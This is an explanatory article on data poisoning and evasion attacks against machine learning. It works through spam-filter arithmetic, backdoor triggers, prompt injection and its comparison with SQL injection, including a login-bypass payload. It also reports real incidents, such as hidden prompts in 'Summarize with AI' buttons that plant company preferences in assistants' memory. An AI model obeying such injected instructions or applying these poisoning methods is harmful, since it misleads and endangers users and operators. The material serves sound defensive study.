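# Data poisoning and evasion attacks on machine learning systems, and the comparison with early web security

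## How a model learns, and the two points at which it can be attacked

Data poisoning and evasion attacks are two ways of deliberately making a machine learning system fail. In data poisoning, an attacker alters or adds training data so that the resulting model behaves as the attacker wants. In an evasion attack, the attacker crafts an input that makes the finished model give a wrong output, without interfering with its training. Such an input is called an adversarial example, and it often differs only slightly from one that the model handles correctly. The study of these attacks and the defences against them is called adversarial machine learning. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) counted more than 11,000 papers in the field between 2021 and July 2024. The attacks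 can be compared with those on the early web, whose developers for years let text from visitors run as commands on their databases.

Both attacks are possible because a machine learning model learns its behaviour from examples. A programmer writes the rule in ordinary software, so an attacker who wants a different rule has to break into the program. In machine learning, a training procedure finds the rule in data, much of which may come from strangers. An attacker who can influence the data therefore has some influence over the rule, and one who can work out the rule, even roughly, can look for inputs that it gets wrong. A spam filter is simple enough to show both attacks with arithmetic.

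### Training a filter

A simple spam filter stores a number, called a weight, for each word in its vocabulary. A positive weight counts as evidence that a message is spam, and a negative weight as evidence that it is legitimate. The filter adds up the weights of the words in a message, plus a constant called the bias, to get a total, z. It then converts z into a score between 0 and 1 with the sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) uses this function to turn a weighted sum of evidence into a probability. The filter blocks any message that scores above 0.5.

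Training sets the model's parameters, which are the weights and the bias. It needs messages that people have labelled as spam or legitimate. If every parameter starts at zero, every message scores 0.5 at first and the filter is useless. The training program computes a message's score p and compares it with the label y, which is 1 for spam and 0 for legitimate mail. A loss function expresses the mismatch as a number. The usual choice here is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the filter gave to the correct label. A spam message scoring 0.924 has a loss of about 0.08, while a legitimate message with the same score has a loss of about 2.58.

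The aim of training is to make the loss small over the whole collection. For each parameter the program works out the gradient, which is the direction and rate at which the loss changes as the parameter changes, and moves the parameter a small step the other way. For this filter the step is easy to write down. Each word in the message has its weight changed by

change = η × (y − p)

where η is the chosen step size, and the bias changes by the same amount. Spam that scores too low therefore raises the weights of its words, and legitimate mail that scores too high lowers them. After many thousands of such steps the program stops, the parameters stay fixed, and the filter goes to work on mail that was not in the collection. The procedure is stochastic gradient descent, and it trains neural networks as well as small filters, as Tsvetkov (2022) points out in lecture slides for an undergraduate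 course.

### Evasion: changing the message

Suppose training has given the filter these invented values: weights of +2.0 for "prize", +1.5 for "claim", −1.5 for "meeting", −1.2 for "agenda" and 0 for every other word, and a bias of −1.0. A message inviting the reader to claim a prize has a total of 2.0 + 1.5 − 1.0 = 2.5 and a score of 0.92, so the filter blocks it. If the spammer adds "meeting" and "agenda" at the bottom, the total drops to −0.2 and the score to 0.45. The filter then lets the message through, although its weights are unchanged and the reader still sees the offer.

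In *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* (2005), Lowd and Meek measured how many harmless words a spammer must add to get a message past a real filter. They tested two kinds of filter, trained on 500,000 messages that volunteer Hotmail users had labelled. Each filter had weights for just under 290,000 words and other features. Adding random dictionary words backfired, because so many spammers were already doing it that such words had become weak evidence of spam. Common English words worked, but it took roughly 850 to 2,100 of them to get half of the blocked spam through. Words that are frequent in ordinary text and rare in spam worked far better, and fewer than 150 were enough with the best word list for each filter. A spammer who could send test messages and see which ones the filter blocked needed only 30.

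One of the two filters, a maximum entropy model, missed 31% less spam than the other, a naive Bayes model. It also had much larger negative weights, and a single feature carried 63% of the weight needed to get a typical blocked message through, compared with 13% for the strongest such feature in the naive Bayes filter. Naive Bayes was still somewhat easier to attack for spammers who had to guess which words to use, because large weights help only attackers who can find them. Accuracy on ordinary mail was a poor guide to how well either filter would resist an attacker.

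### Poisoning: changing the filter

The same spammer can also attack the training data. Mail providers retrain their filters on messages that users report, and a spammer can open user accounts. Suppose the spammer sends the prize message to two such accounts and reports it from both as "not spam". Each report adds the message to the training data with the label y = 0. With a step size of 0.5, the first report lowers the bias and the weights of "prize" and "claim" by 0.5 × 0.924 = 0.46 each. The message then scores 0.75, so the second report lowers each of them by another 0.38.

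| | Before | After two false reports |
|---|---|---|
| Weight of "prize" | +2.00 | +1.16 |
| Weight of "claim" | +1.50 | +0.66 |
| Weight of "meeting" | −1.50 | −1.50 |
| Weight of "agenda" | −1.20 | −1.20 |
| Bias | −1.00 | −1.84 |
| Score of the prize message | 0.924 | 0.496 |

The original message now gets through with no added words, whoever sends it. Two reports are enough only because the filter is tiny and the step is large. In a real system, honest reports about similar spam keep pushing the weights back up, and the attacker has to outweigh them with false reports, which may be why real attempts are so big. Bursztein (2018), in *Attacks against machine learning*, described spam groups reporting huge amounts of spam to Gmail as legitimate, with at least four large attempts between late November 2017 and early 2018.

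Poisoning can work even when every label is correct. Suppose a spammer sends mail made up of the words "meeting" and "agenda", and the recipients correctly mark it as spam. In the toy filter, three such messages raise the score of a genuine message with those two words from 0.02 to 0.54, so the filter blocks it. In 2008, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues carried out this attack on SpamBayes, a filter with over 700,000 downloads. They assumed that an organisation retrained the filter regularly, for example weekly, on the mail it received. Their attack messages contained an entire English dictionary of 98,568 words. When these messages made up 1% of a training set of 10,000, the filter misjudged so much legitimate mail that most users would have had no reason to keep using it.

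The 1% figure counts messages, and the messages were enormous. At 2% of the messages, the dictionary mail contained about seven times as many words as the original training set, and an administrator who checked its size would probably have noticed. A narrower version of the attack is harder to spot. The attacker tries to block one particular message, such as a competitor's bid for a contract, by sending spam containing words that the bid is likely to use. Nelson and colleagues changed the filter's classification of 60% of the targets with 300 attack messages and only 30% of the target's words guessed correctly.

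Spam researchers of the time did not always separate the two kinds of attack. Virus Bulletin's *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (2006) discussed both damage to a filter's training and words added to slip past a filter under one title. The distinction matters because a remedy for one can make the other easier. In preliminary tests, Lowd and Meek found that frequent retraining worked well against added words, especially when recent messages were given more weight. But this also helps a poisoner, whose messages can then influence the filter sooner and more strongly.

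### The assumption that an adversary breaks

Developers normally judge a model by holding back some labelled data, training on the rest, and counting the correct answers on the part held back. The result indicates future performance only if future data come from the same source as the test data. Statisticians call this assumption "independent and identically distributed", meaning that each example, before and after deployment, is a separate draw from one fixed distribution.

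Spammers change their messages in response to the filter. Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, observed that practically all data mining methods assumed that the data miner's actions did not affect the process producing the data, and that spam, fraud and intrusion detection all violated this assumption. Methods already existed for following data that change for innocent reasons, as when a new product brings new words into the mail. Dalvi and colleagues argued that these methods do not solve the problem, because they do not let the change depend on the classifier. A spammer chooses words according to how the filter weighs them, and would have no reason to write "meeting" if the filter gave it a weight of zero.

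They therefore treated filtering as a game. Each change to a message has a cost for the adversary, who gains if the message gets through. The adversary makes the lowest-cost set of changes that fools the filter, or none if that cost exceeds the gain. For example, a spammer will not disguise an advertisement so heavily that it no longer sells anything. The filter's designer then works out which messages are likely to be disguised spam and adjusts the filter, and the adversary can move again. In their experiments on spam, a filter built this way greatly outperformed one trained in the standard way. This result depends on the generous assumption that each side knows the other's costs and the adversary knows the filter completely.

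In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the model's internals, and in a black-box attack, the attacker does not. In *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek called it unrealistic to assume that an attacker has perfect knowledge, and showed how an attacker could learn enough about a simple filter to attack it.

Histories of the field usually start with this work on spam in 2004 and 2005, although many later papers start with 2014, when researchers found that image-recognising neural networks were easy to fool with changes people could not see. In *Wild Patterns*, Biggio and Roli call the later date a misconception and credit Dalvi and colleagues with the first paper. Vassilev and colleagues trace evasion back further, to theoretical work by Kearns and Li in 1988, and fake fingerprints had fooled biometric scanners before 2004. But spam filtering was where researchers studied a learning system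 and a paid opponent adapting to each other, and the contest went on for years. In 2005 spammers began to put their text inside images, where word-based filters could not read it. Defenders extracted the text with character recognition software, and spammers responded by covering the images with noise, much like the distorted letters that websites use to keep out bots.

### Where data enters a language model

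Large language models are much more complex than a list of word weights, but they are trained in the same basic way. Jurafsky and Martin describe a neural network as a stack of classifiers like the one above, and next-word prediction as a classification in which every word is a class. The program compares the model's prediction with the word that actually follows, computes a loss, and adjusts the parameters. The biggest change for security is the number of places where outside data comes in.

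Pretraining is the first stage of a language model's training, and it uses a very large collection of text, much of it from the public web. Vassilev and colleagues cite an estimate that a model with 520 billion parameters would need about 11 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). Nobody labels this text by hand, because the label for each sequence of words is the word that follows it. Anyone whose web page ends up in the collection has therefore supplied both examples and their correct answers.

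Post-training then shapes the model into an assistant or agent. It uses much less data, such as example answers written by people, or people's judgements about which of two answers is better. A further round of training turns these judgements into a reward for the model to maximise. Developers choose post-training data more carefully, but they may gather it from many contributors, and a dishonest contributor can add poison. Many companies also continue training a model that somebody else built, and inherit whatever it learned from its earlier data.

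After release, some developers retrain their models on user feedback, such as clicks on a thumbs-up button, just as mail providers retrain spam filters on clicks of the "not spam" button. In both cases, attackers can poison the training data by submitting false feedback.

In retrieval-augmented generation, a program searches a collection of documents for passages relevant to the user's question and adds them to the model's input, so that the model can use facts that were not in its training data. An attacker who plants a document in the collection does not change the model's parameters. The document affects the output only when the finished model reads it, so this is an attack at deployment, like evasion, although some papers call it poisoning.

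An attacker can also plant a document that contains instructions for a language model. In this attack, called prompt injection, the model follows the instructions even though it received the text only as material to process. According to Vassilev and colleagues, the attack works because instructions and data reach the model through the same channel. They compare this weakness to the flaw behind decades-old attacks on website databases.

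Some attacks, such as backdoors, need access at both stages. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that a model shows only when its input contains a chosen signal, called the trigger, such as a small white square in the corner of a picture. The toy filter can have a backdoor too. If the spammer reports a batch of spam containing a made-up word as legitimate, training lowers the weights of "prize", "claim" and the made-up word. Honest reports gradually restore the weights of the two ordinary words, but the made-up word keeps its low weight because no one else writes it. For the same reason, a test on normal mail will not reveal that messages containing the word get through.

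### Stealing a model or its data

Attackers use poisoning and evasion to change what a model does, and a separate family of attacks to extract information. In model extraction, the attacker sends many queries to a model and uses the answers to build a copy. In membership inference, the attacker tries to determine whether a particular record was in the training data, a disclosure that is harmful in itself if the data came from, say, patients with a rare disease. Other methods recover pieces of the training text. Bursztein treats theft as a separate class, while Vassilev and colleagues place it under privacy. Extraction can also help an attacker change what a model does, because the attacker can study the internals of a good copy to prepare white-box attacks against the original.

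## How websites came to resist injection attacks, and why machine learning is compared with them

During the 1990s many websites changed from collections of fixed pages into programs that assembled each page from a database. These programs sent commands to the database in SQL, a language for storing and retrieving records. Many built the commands by pasting in whatever a visitor had typed, so a visitor could change a command by typing a piece of SQL. This attack, called SQL injection, troubled developers for well over a decade, and writers on machine learning security often cite it as a warning.

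### A login query and its repair

Suppose a site keeps a table of users and builds its login query like this, with plus signs joining the pieces of text:

```
"SELECT * FROM users WHERE name = '" + name + "' AND password = '" + password + "'"
```

If a visitor enters the name alice and the password tulip42, the database receives this command:

```
SELECT * FROM users WHERE name = 'alice' AND password = 'tulip42'
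```

The database returns Alice's record if both the name and the password match, and the site then logs the visitor in. (A real site should store only a scrambled form of the password, but the example is simpler without it.) An attacker who does not know the password can enter `alice' --` as the name and any letter as the password. The command becomes:

```
SELECT * FROM users WHERE name = 'alice' --' AND password = 'x'
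```

The quotation mark after "alice" ends the name early. Two hyphens begin a comment in SQL, so the database ignores the rest of the line, including the password check, and returns Alice's record. The site then logs the attacker in as Alice. The database has worked correctly, but the attacker has written part of the command it ran.

The same flaw can affect an honest visitor. If someone called O'Brien tries to log in, the apostrophe ends the name after the O, the leftover letters are not valid SQL, and the site reports an error.

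A parameterised query removes the flaw. The developer fixes the command in advance and marks the places where values will go:

```
SELECT * FROM users WHERE name = ? AND password = ?
```

The program passes the two values separately. The database works out the structure of the command before it handles them, so nothing in a value can alter that structure. If the attacker enters `alice' --` again, the database looks for a user with exactly that name and finds none. O'Brien can log in normally. Some database libraries get the same result by inserting the values into the command with the correct quoting. Willison (2022) describes the method this way in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), explains in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that the repair fixes the root of the problem, because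 the database can never interpret the input as an instruction.

### Why filtering does not work

Keeping the joined query and screening the input for anything that looks like SQL would miss some attacks and block some honest visitors. A filter that blocks "select" and "drop" would miss the attack on Alice's account, which contains no SQL keyword, but would stop a visitor who writes "drop me a line". Blocking apostrophes would reject names such as O'Brien.

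A more careful filter doubles every apostrophe, which the database then treats as an ordinary character in the text. One of Microsoft's web tools already did this in 1998, when a hacker writing as rain.forest.puppy showed in *NT Web Technology Vulnerabilities* that it still failed on numbers. SQL does not need quotation marks around a number, so a page that looked up a telephone number inserted it into the command without them. An attacker could therefore add a second command after the number without using an apostrophe, leaving the filter nothing to double.

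A developer can close that gap too, by checking that a number contains only digits. Each such fix deals with inputs that somebody has already thought of, but an attacker can look for others. In *I don't know how to solve prompt injection* (2022), Willison argued that if a protection against SQL injection worked in 99% of cases, someone would eventually find an exploit in the rest. Parameterised queries, by contrast, give 100% protection, as Willison (2025) wrote in reply to people who say that no security fix is perfect.

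That figure applies to each query written in this way, and a site may have thousands of queries. One joined query left in an old page can be enough for an attacker. Placeholders can also stand only for values, so a site that lets visitors choose which column to sort by needs a different safeguard, usually a fixed list of permitted column names.

### The history, from 1998 to safer defaults

rain.forest.puppy's 1998 article appeared on 25 December in *Phrack*, an online magazine for hackers. It explained that Microsoft's SQL Server would run several commands sent together, so a visitor could "piggyback" a command onto the site's own. The attacker did not need the database password or a way through the firewall, because the web page already had access to the database. A colleague of the author had reported the problem to Microsoft, which, by the article's account, replied that it was not a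 problem. The article's closing advice included keeping raw SQL out of web applications and passing the visitor's input as parameters, which eventually became the remedy. rain.forest.puppy had tested only one database product and asked readers whether others had the same weakness.

In February 2000 the same hacker sent an advisory, *How I hacked PacketStorm*, to Bugtraq, a mailing list on software vulnerabilities. It described breaking into a security website by sending SQL commands to its discussion forum software. A year later the attack was familiar to specialists but not to most developers. *Web Application Disassembly with ODBC Error Messages*, Litchfield's paper for the 2001 Black Hat security conference, showed how to bypass login pages and read or change a site's data. Litchfield called the mistake "all too common" and attributed it to a lack of understanding, or complete ignorance,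 of the problem. A columnist for the trade magazine eWeek later admitted to having written code with this mistake, and asked, "who knew at the time?"

Network firewalls in the early 2000s controlled which computers could connect to which services, but did not examine what a visitor typed into a form. Attackers easily got past them for this reason, according to Stack Overflow's January 2023 article *AI applications open new security vulnerabilities*. The article says the industry then recovered quickly. Companies installed web application firewalls, which inspect the requests themselves, and began to review source code for security flaws. Later they automated much of the checking, with static tools that analyse the code and dynamic tools that send test inputs to a running application.

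Websites were slow to become resistant to SQL injection. David C puts the peak of the attacks at around 2010, about twelve years after *Phrack* printed the remedy. By then SQL was a core part of many websites, and few of them had dealt with the risk. Better defaults came only after a decade of break-ins and data leaks. Web frameworks, which supply ready-made code for common tasks, increasingly built the queries themselves and passed values as parameters, so the easiest way for developers to query a database was also safe. This gave more lasting protection than a web application firewall could, because a firewall filters requests but leaves the flawed query in place.

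The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a nonprofit, helped spread knowledge of the attack through its periodic list of the ten most serious risks to web applications. Injection, a category that includes SQL injection, ranked first in the 2010, 2013 and 2017 editions.

### How common SQL injection is now

David C wrote in December 2025 that SQL injection is "now rarely seen in websites". The two best-known rankings of software flaws seem to conflict on this.

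In OWASP's *The Ten Most Critical Web Application Security Risks* (2025), the eighth edition of the list, injection is fifth, down from third in 2021. The fall is weak evidence of progress, because the categories just above and below injection in 2021 also fell two places when two others overtook all three. The injection category covers 38 types of weakness, from cross-site scripting, in which an attacker's text runs as code in another visitor's browser, to SQL injection. OWASP rates cross-site scripting as high in frequency and low in impact, and SQL injection as low in frequency and high in impact.

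MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses* (2025) ranks cross-site scripting first and SQL injection second, up from third the year before. MITRE, a US nonprofit, based the ranking on 39,080 published records of software vulnerabilities. Its *2025 CWE Top 25 Key Insights* (2025) reports that the number of records attributed to SQL injection grew by almost 1,000 in a year. MITRE attributes such increases partly to the growing total of records and to gaps in the previous year's classification, so SQL injection itself may not have become more common. Only four of the SQL injection flaws were on the list of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have exploited, compared with 20 for the similar flaw that lets an attacker run operating system commands.

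The sources disagree mostly because they count different things. MITRE's data contain one record per flaw, whether the flaw is in an add-on with a few dozen users or in software that runs a million sites. Flaws in code that a company wrote for its own website usually get no record. OWASP's figures are more relevant because they measure the share of tested applications that have a given weakness at least once. They cover more than 2.8 million applications, but the sample is not random, since most of the data come from companies that sell security testing. The data are still consistent with the claim by David C, who gives no figure for "rarely".

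Any given website therefore seems unlikely to have an SQL injection flaw, although developers still introduce such flaws into new software. GCVE's *CWE-89*, an entry in a public vulnerability database, lists 28,971 cases. Parameterised queries have been available throughout, but they protect software only where developers use them.

### Who has compared machine learning with the early web

By 2020, researchers had published comparisons of machine learning security with older computer security. In *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives* (February 2020), Kumar, Nyström and colleagues used interviews with organisations to list the gaps in securing machine learning. They judged these gaps against the Security Development Lifecycle, a process that builds security checks into each stage of writing software. They wanted the process, which already covered attacks on ordinary code,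 to cover attacks on models too.

The technology writer Ben Dickson brought SQL injection into the argument in December 2020, in an article that The Next Web published in 2021 as *Adversarial attacks are a ticking time bomb, but no one cares*. He observed that SQL injection became widespread when sites with databases replaced static ones, and expected attacks on machine learning to spread in the same way as more applications used it. The 2023 article from Stack Overflow makes the comparison most fully for poisoning and evasion. It calls attacks on AI systems a potential blind spot like SQL injection, and predicts "the same havoc" unless companies introduce technical controls and governance.

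Prompt injection is named after SQL injection. In September 2022 Riley Goodside showed that the language model GPT-3, when told to translate a text, would instead follow instructions contained in the text, even if the prompt had warned of such tricks. Willison proposed the name the next day and used code to show the parallel. A developer joined fixed instructions to a user's text to make a prompt, just as careless web developers had joined SQL to a visitor's text to make a query.

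This parallel is technical, since both attacks exploit the mixing of instructions and data in one piece of text. Writers who compare poisoning and evasion with SQL injection mean that developers are again releasing vulnerable systems faster than anyone is securing them. The attacks themselves work differently. A spammer who adds "meeting" to a message, for example, is not inserting a command or using a misplaced quotation mark to get past the filter.

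The security technologist Bruce Schneier has chosen different precedents. Commenting in Fortune (2023) on a contest at the DefCon hacker conference in which participants tried to break chatbots, he said, "This is computer security 30 years ago". Nobody had published an account of SQL injection by 1993, so the remark applies to computer security in general. His essay *Attacking Machine Learning Systems* (2020) compared the field with cryptography in the 1990s. Attacks were easy to find then too, and researchers often broke new defences soon after publication, until they understood better how attack and defence interact.

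### The four claims in the comparison

The argument that machine learning is today where websites were around 2000 combines four claims:

1. The people who build machine learning systems do not know the attacks.
2. Common tools make the unsafe way of building a system the easy way.
3. Systems spread before anyone deals with the flaw.
4. A general repair exists, and builders will adopt it once losses mount.

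Litchfield's 2001 complaint about ignorance has close modern equivalents. Stack Overflow says that cybersecurity teams lack awareness of poisoning and evasion, and that their usual checks, such as installing updates and scanning for known vulnerabilities, do not cover these attacks. In The Daily Swig's *Security industry needs to tackle nascent AI threats before it's too late* (2021), Eugene Neelou of the security company Adversa instead said that nobody was responsible for the security of machine learning. Security teams overlooked it, and specialists in responsible AI often considered it outside their job. Such a company could know all about the attacks and still do nothing, so training would not help it much.

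In web code, the most direct way to build a query was to join strings, and Microsoft's ASP pages inserted a visitor's text into the query unchanged. In IDC, an older Microsoft format, developers could not add the necessary checks at all, and rain.forest.puppy advised switching to ASP. In machine learning, the easy route is often to download a trained model or training data. Dickson wrote in The Next Web that a developer who knew only the basics of deep learning could add someone else's trained model to an application, and that an attacker could publish a model with a hidden backdoor for thousands of developers to use. According to The Daily Swig, the public platforms where developers download ready-made training data had no safeguards against poisoned data at the time. Willison was surprised to find that joining strings was also the normal way to use the programming interface of GPT-3, a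 language model.

The claim that systems spread first is about timing, so it could be true even if every developer knew about the attacks. Once thousands of applications depend on an unsafe design, someone has to find and change each one. David C sees a risk that prompt injection will follow this pattern, because companies are on course to put generative AI into most applications, and warns that a similar wave of breaches may follow if they do not design them with the attack in mind. Stack Overflow makes the same point about models that already contribute to decisions in healthcare, finance and law enforcement.

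The prediction that machine learning will eventually recover depends on the fourth claim, which can be false even if the other three are true. In that case, machine learning would suffer breaches as the web did but would not recover as the web did. Few people who make the comparison say that a general repair already exists. Stack Overflow concedes that there is no quick patch and recommends partial measures, such as watching for suspicious series of queries and training models on adversarial examples. Dickson explained that repair is difficult because the cause of an adversarial example is spread across thousands or millions of parameters, whereas a security analyst can find the line of code that causes an SQL injection. Gary McGraw of the Berryville Institute of Machine Learning warned in Fortune against hoping to "sprinkle some magic security dust" on finished systems. Schneier's comparison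 with cryptography is more hopeful, but it requires only that researchers will eventually find good defences.

Willison at first hoped for a direct equivalent of the parameterised query, which would let developers give the model its instructions and the untrusted text separately. A reader pointed out that one version of GPT-3 already accepted separate instructions and input, and that prompt injection still worked on it. By April 2023 Willison considered such a separation extremely difficult, if not impossible, with the current design of language models. David C doubts that prompt injection will ever be completely fixed, and for that reason considers the comparison with SQL injection dangerous.

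A parameterised query prevents a visitor's name from changing the structure of a command, and the developer loses nothing because the name never needs to do that. A spam filter, however, must let the words of a message affect its verdict and let labelled messages affect its weights during training, so a developer cannot remove that influence and still have a filter. Any general defence against poisoning and evasion would therefore have to limit how much an attacker can achieve through data that the model must still use.

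## Deciding which attackers to defend against

A defence that stops one attacker may do nothing against another. If a mail provider counts only one "not spam" report a day from each account, a spammer with ten accounts can hardly change the filter, but one with a million accounts still can. Security engineers therefore start with a threat model, a statement of what the attacker wants, knows, can change and can spend. They need one to judge whether a defence has worked.

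### Goal, knowledge, access and budget

In the NIST taxonomy, Vassilev and colleagues sort attackers' goals by the harm they cause. An availability breakdown stops other people from relying on the system. An integrity violation makes the system produce the outputs the attacker wants, and a privacy compromise reveals information about the model or its data. Someone who poisons training data may want the model to fail generally, as in the dictionary attack on SpamBayes, or to make one chosen error, such as blocking a competitor's bid, or to contain a backdoor. General failure is the easiest to notice because it lowers the model's accuracy in ordinary tests, whereas a single planted error or a backdoor barely changes it.

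Researchers do not always agree on the label for an attack. *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (Nelson, Barreno and colleagues) classes poisoning a spam filter to block a competitor's bid as an availability attack, because legitimate mail goes missing. NIST classes poisoning aimed at a few chosen inputs as an integrity attack. It is safer to state the attacker's goal in plain words, such as "the buyer never sees our competitor's bid".

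The attacker's knowledge can range from white-box to black-box. In a grey-box attack, for example, the attacker may know the model's design but not its parameters. Vassilev and colleagues consider black-box attacks the most practical, and say the main reason to study white-box attacks is to test a system against the worst case. Knowledge of the victim can matter as much as knowledge of the model. In tests by Nelson and colleagues, an attacker who knew the target message well could keep it out of the inbox 90% of the time, more often than one who had to guess its words.

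For access, the taxonomy lists six capabilities. Here they are for a mail filter:

| Capability | Example |
|---|---|
| Training data control | Sending messages that the provider adds to its training set |
| Label limit | Being unable to choose whether those messages count as spam |
| Testing data control | Choosing the words of a message that the finished filter will judge |
| Query access | Sending test messages to one's own account to see which arrive |
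| Model control | Changing the filter's stored weights |
| Source code control | Changing the training program or a library that it uses |

Label limit restricts the attacker, although the taxonomy lists it with the capabilities. Any spammer can choose words and send test messages, but changing a model's weights or code usually takes an insider, a break-in or a dishonest supplier. Query access is easy to underestimate. According to Vassilev and colleagues, recent black-box methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries to fool a classifier.

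The attacker's budget covers money, working time, accounts, queries and the number of poisoned items they can place. For evasion, it also covers how far they may change an input.

### How large a change to allow

*Practical Attacks on Machine Learning* (2022), a study of Windows malware, writes the limit on a change as g(δ) ≤ ε, where δ is the change, g measures its size, and ε is the perturbation budget, the largest size allowed. In the toy spam filter, g could count added words. The unmodified prize message scores 0.92. If the budget is one word, the spammer's best choice is "meeting", which lowers the score only to 0.73, and the filter still blocks the message. With a budget of two words the message gets through, so calling the filter "robust" is meaningless without stating the budget.

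For images, the result also depends on how g measures size. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers, each between 0 and 255. The table uses the three most common measures to compare faint noise over the whole picture with a small sticker.

| Measure | Noise: every number changes by 8 | Sticker: 20 × 20 black pixels turn white |
|---|---|---|
| L0, how many numbers change | 150,528 | 1,200 |
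| L2, the square root of the sum of the squared changes | 3,104 | 8,833 |
| L∞, the largest single change | 8 | 255 |

The sticker is a smaller change than the noise when measured by L0, but a larger one by the other two measures. An engineer who tests a model with an L∞ budget of 8 has tested it against the noise but has learned little about how it handles the sticker.

Researchers like small budgets because a person would still give the changed picture the same label, so a different answer from the model is clearly an error. But a real attacker seldom needs to keep a change small or invisible. Spammers can easily add hundreds of words below an offer. Vassilev and colleagues recount that in the second half of 2020 the identity-checking service ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its face recognition, many of them part of fraudulent claims for unemployment benefits. People wore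 masks, used deepfakes or held up pictures of somebody else. A wig is a large change by any of the three measures, and US prosecutors later said that a New Jersey man had used wigs to get fake driver's licences verified as part of a $2.5 million fraud.

The main limit on these attackers is that the input must still do its job. Spam must still show the reader the offer, and malware must still run. This requirement can be looser than a small limit ε on the size of the change, but it can also be stricter, since methods designed for images often produce network traffic that could not exist.

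Tests that let the attacker change very little are still useful for finding weaknesses, because a model that fails them will also fail when the attacker may change more. But a model that passes may still be vulnerable to larger changes, such as a person putting on a wig.

### What attackers have done to deployed systems

In March 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that learned new language from the people who talked to it on Twitter and other services. In less than a day it was posting racist and sexist abuse, and Microsoft took it down. Vassilev and colleagues list this as a poisoning attack, but CNN (2016) reported that Tay would also repeat whatever followed the words "repeat after me". Repeating a phrase takes no learning, so posts made this way are not evidence of poisoning. The attackers needed to know only what they could find out by chatting with Tay. Microsoft called the episode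 a "coordinated attack". The attackers embarrassed the company but made no obvious profit.

The spam groups that falsely reported spam to Gmail as legitimate had a commercial motive. They knew the filter learned from users' reports, and they did not need to know its weights. Bursztein counts them among the most advanced spammers but gives no figure for how much extra spam they got delivered.

In 2019 the Australian company Skylight Cyber found a way past Cylance's antivirus product, which used a neural network to separate malicious programs from harmless ones. The researchers analysed the product closely and found it was biased in favour of a popular video game. According to SC Media, Cylance's programmers had put some of the game's files on a list of safe programs. The researchers added text from the game to the end of malicious files, which still ran as before. CERT Coordination Center's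 *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019) gives the reported success rate as about 85% of the malicious files tested, while Cylance measured 50% in its own tests. Cylance released a patch three days after Skylight published. Skylight's attack was a demonstration, and Vassilev and colleagues know of no criminal use of it.

More recently, companies have targeted AI assistants by hiding instructions in the "Summarize with AI" buttons on their web pages (Microsoft, 2026). Clicking the button sends the reader's assistant a prompt to remember the company as a trusted source or to recommend it first. If the assistant stores this in its memory, its later answers may favour the company. Microsoft found more than 50 such prompts from 31 companies in 14 industries, and the tools for making them were free. The companies needed to know only that a link can carry a prompt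 and that the assistant has a memory.

Microsoft calls the technique "AI Recommendation Poisoning", but it is a prompt injection with a lasting effect and does not change the model's parameters. The 50 prompts were also only attempts, and many may have failed. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, 2026) tested a related technique, hiding instructions in web pages, and found that smaller models obeyed in up to 8% of cases when they received the page as plain text. Fraudsters have tried hiding instructions to get past automated checks. *Fooling AI Agents*, a report by Unit 42 at the security company Palo Alto Networks, includes the first case its researchers had seen of hidden instructions aimed at an AI system that reviews advertisements.

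### Do real attackers need advanced methods?

Much of the research on evasion uses gradients, as training does. An attacker with white-box access calculates them for the input instead of the parameters, to find small changes that will push the model towards a wrong answer. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) argued that attackers outside the laboratory use much simpler methods.

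"Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients" reports that a search of the AI Incident Database, a public collection of harmful failures, found no case that came from adversarial examples or gradients. The paper also examines data from a security company's phishing detector, which uses deep learning to recognise fraudulent web pages. It reports that the detector was uncertain about roughly 9,000 pages in July 2022, although Vassilev and colleagues give the number as 4,600. Most of these pages were unlike anything in the training data. In 100 pages that did show deliberate evasion, the phishers had used simple tricks such as cropping, masking or blurring images.

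Deployed systems also give attackers less information than laboratory models do. Facebook's spam detection has several layers that combine machine learning with other techniques, so an attacker has to do more than fool a neural network. The first layers block large-scale attacks, including long series of test queries, and few events reach the deep learning models in later layers. The system's response is delayed and depends on several layers, which makes it hard for a spammer to learn from it.

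Apruzzese and colleagues also criticised how researchers measure the resources an attack requires. In a 2021 contest to evade a phishing detector with as few queries as possible, the winning team used 320 queries and the third-placed team used 608. Both relied only on their knowledge of phishing. But the winners were the last to submit and the third-placed team was the first, so the attack that used the fewest queries may have taken a lot of working time. Of 88 papers on adversarial machine learning at the four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021, only three gave a cost in money, and none counted human effort.

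This evidence shows what is common among the attacks that people notice. The phishing sample contained only pages that the detector classified with low confidence, so it excluded any page that the detector confidently classified as harmless. An incident database likewise includes only attacks that somebody discovered and reported. Apruzzese and colleagues wrote "We cannot prove it (yet)" in answer to whether real attackers compute gradients. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) still cited their finding of no concrete evidence that anyone had used gradients to evade a network intrusion detector.

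Harder attacks may be possible even when attackers use only easy ones. Attackers who want money will normally choose the easiest method that works, and once a defender blocks it, the next easiest becomes attractive. An attack that is hard to develop can also become easy for others to use. Skylight's analysis of Cylance took expertise, but the CERT Coordination Center pointed out that afterwards even unsophisticated attackers could append the text to any program they had.

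An attacker also doesn't need gradients to find the same weaknesses. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) used gradients, but suggested that an attacker could instead try random changes and keep the best one each time. Gradients mainly speed up the search, so it makes sense for defenders to test with white-box attacks even if they never expect to face one.

The dispute is mostly about what to defend against first. A company that has not yet dealt with blurred logos or false reports should start with those, and Apruzzese and colleagues see value even in a defence that stops only attackers with limited knowledge. The argument is weaker for a military system or a bank, where one successful attack could justify months of expert work by the attacker.

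### Two threat models side by side

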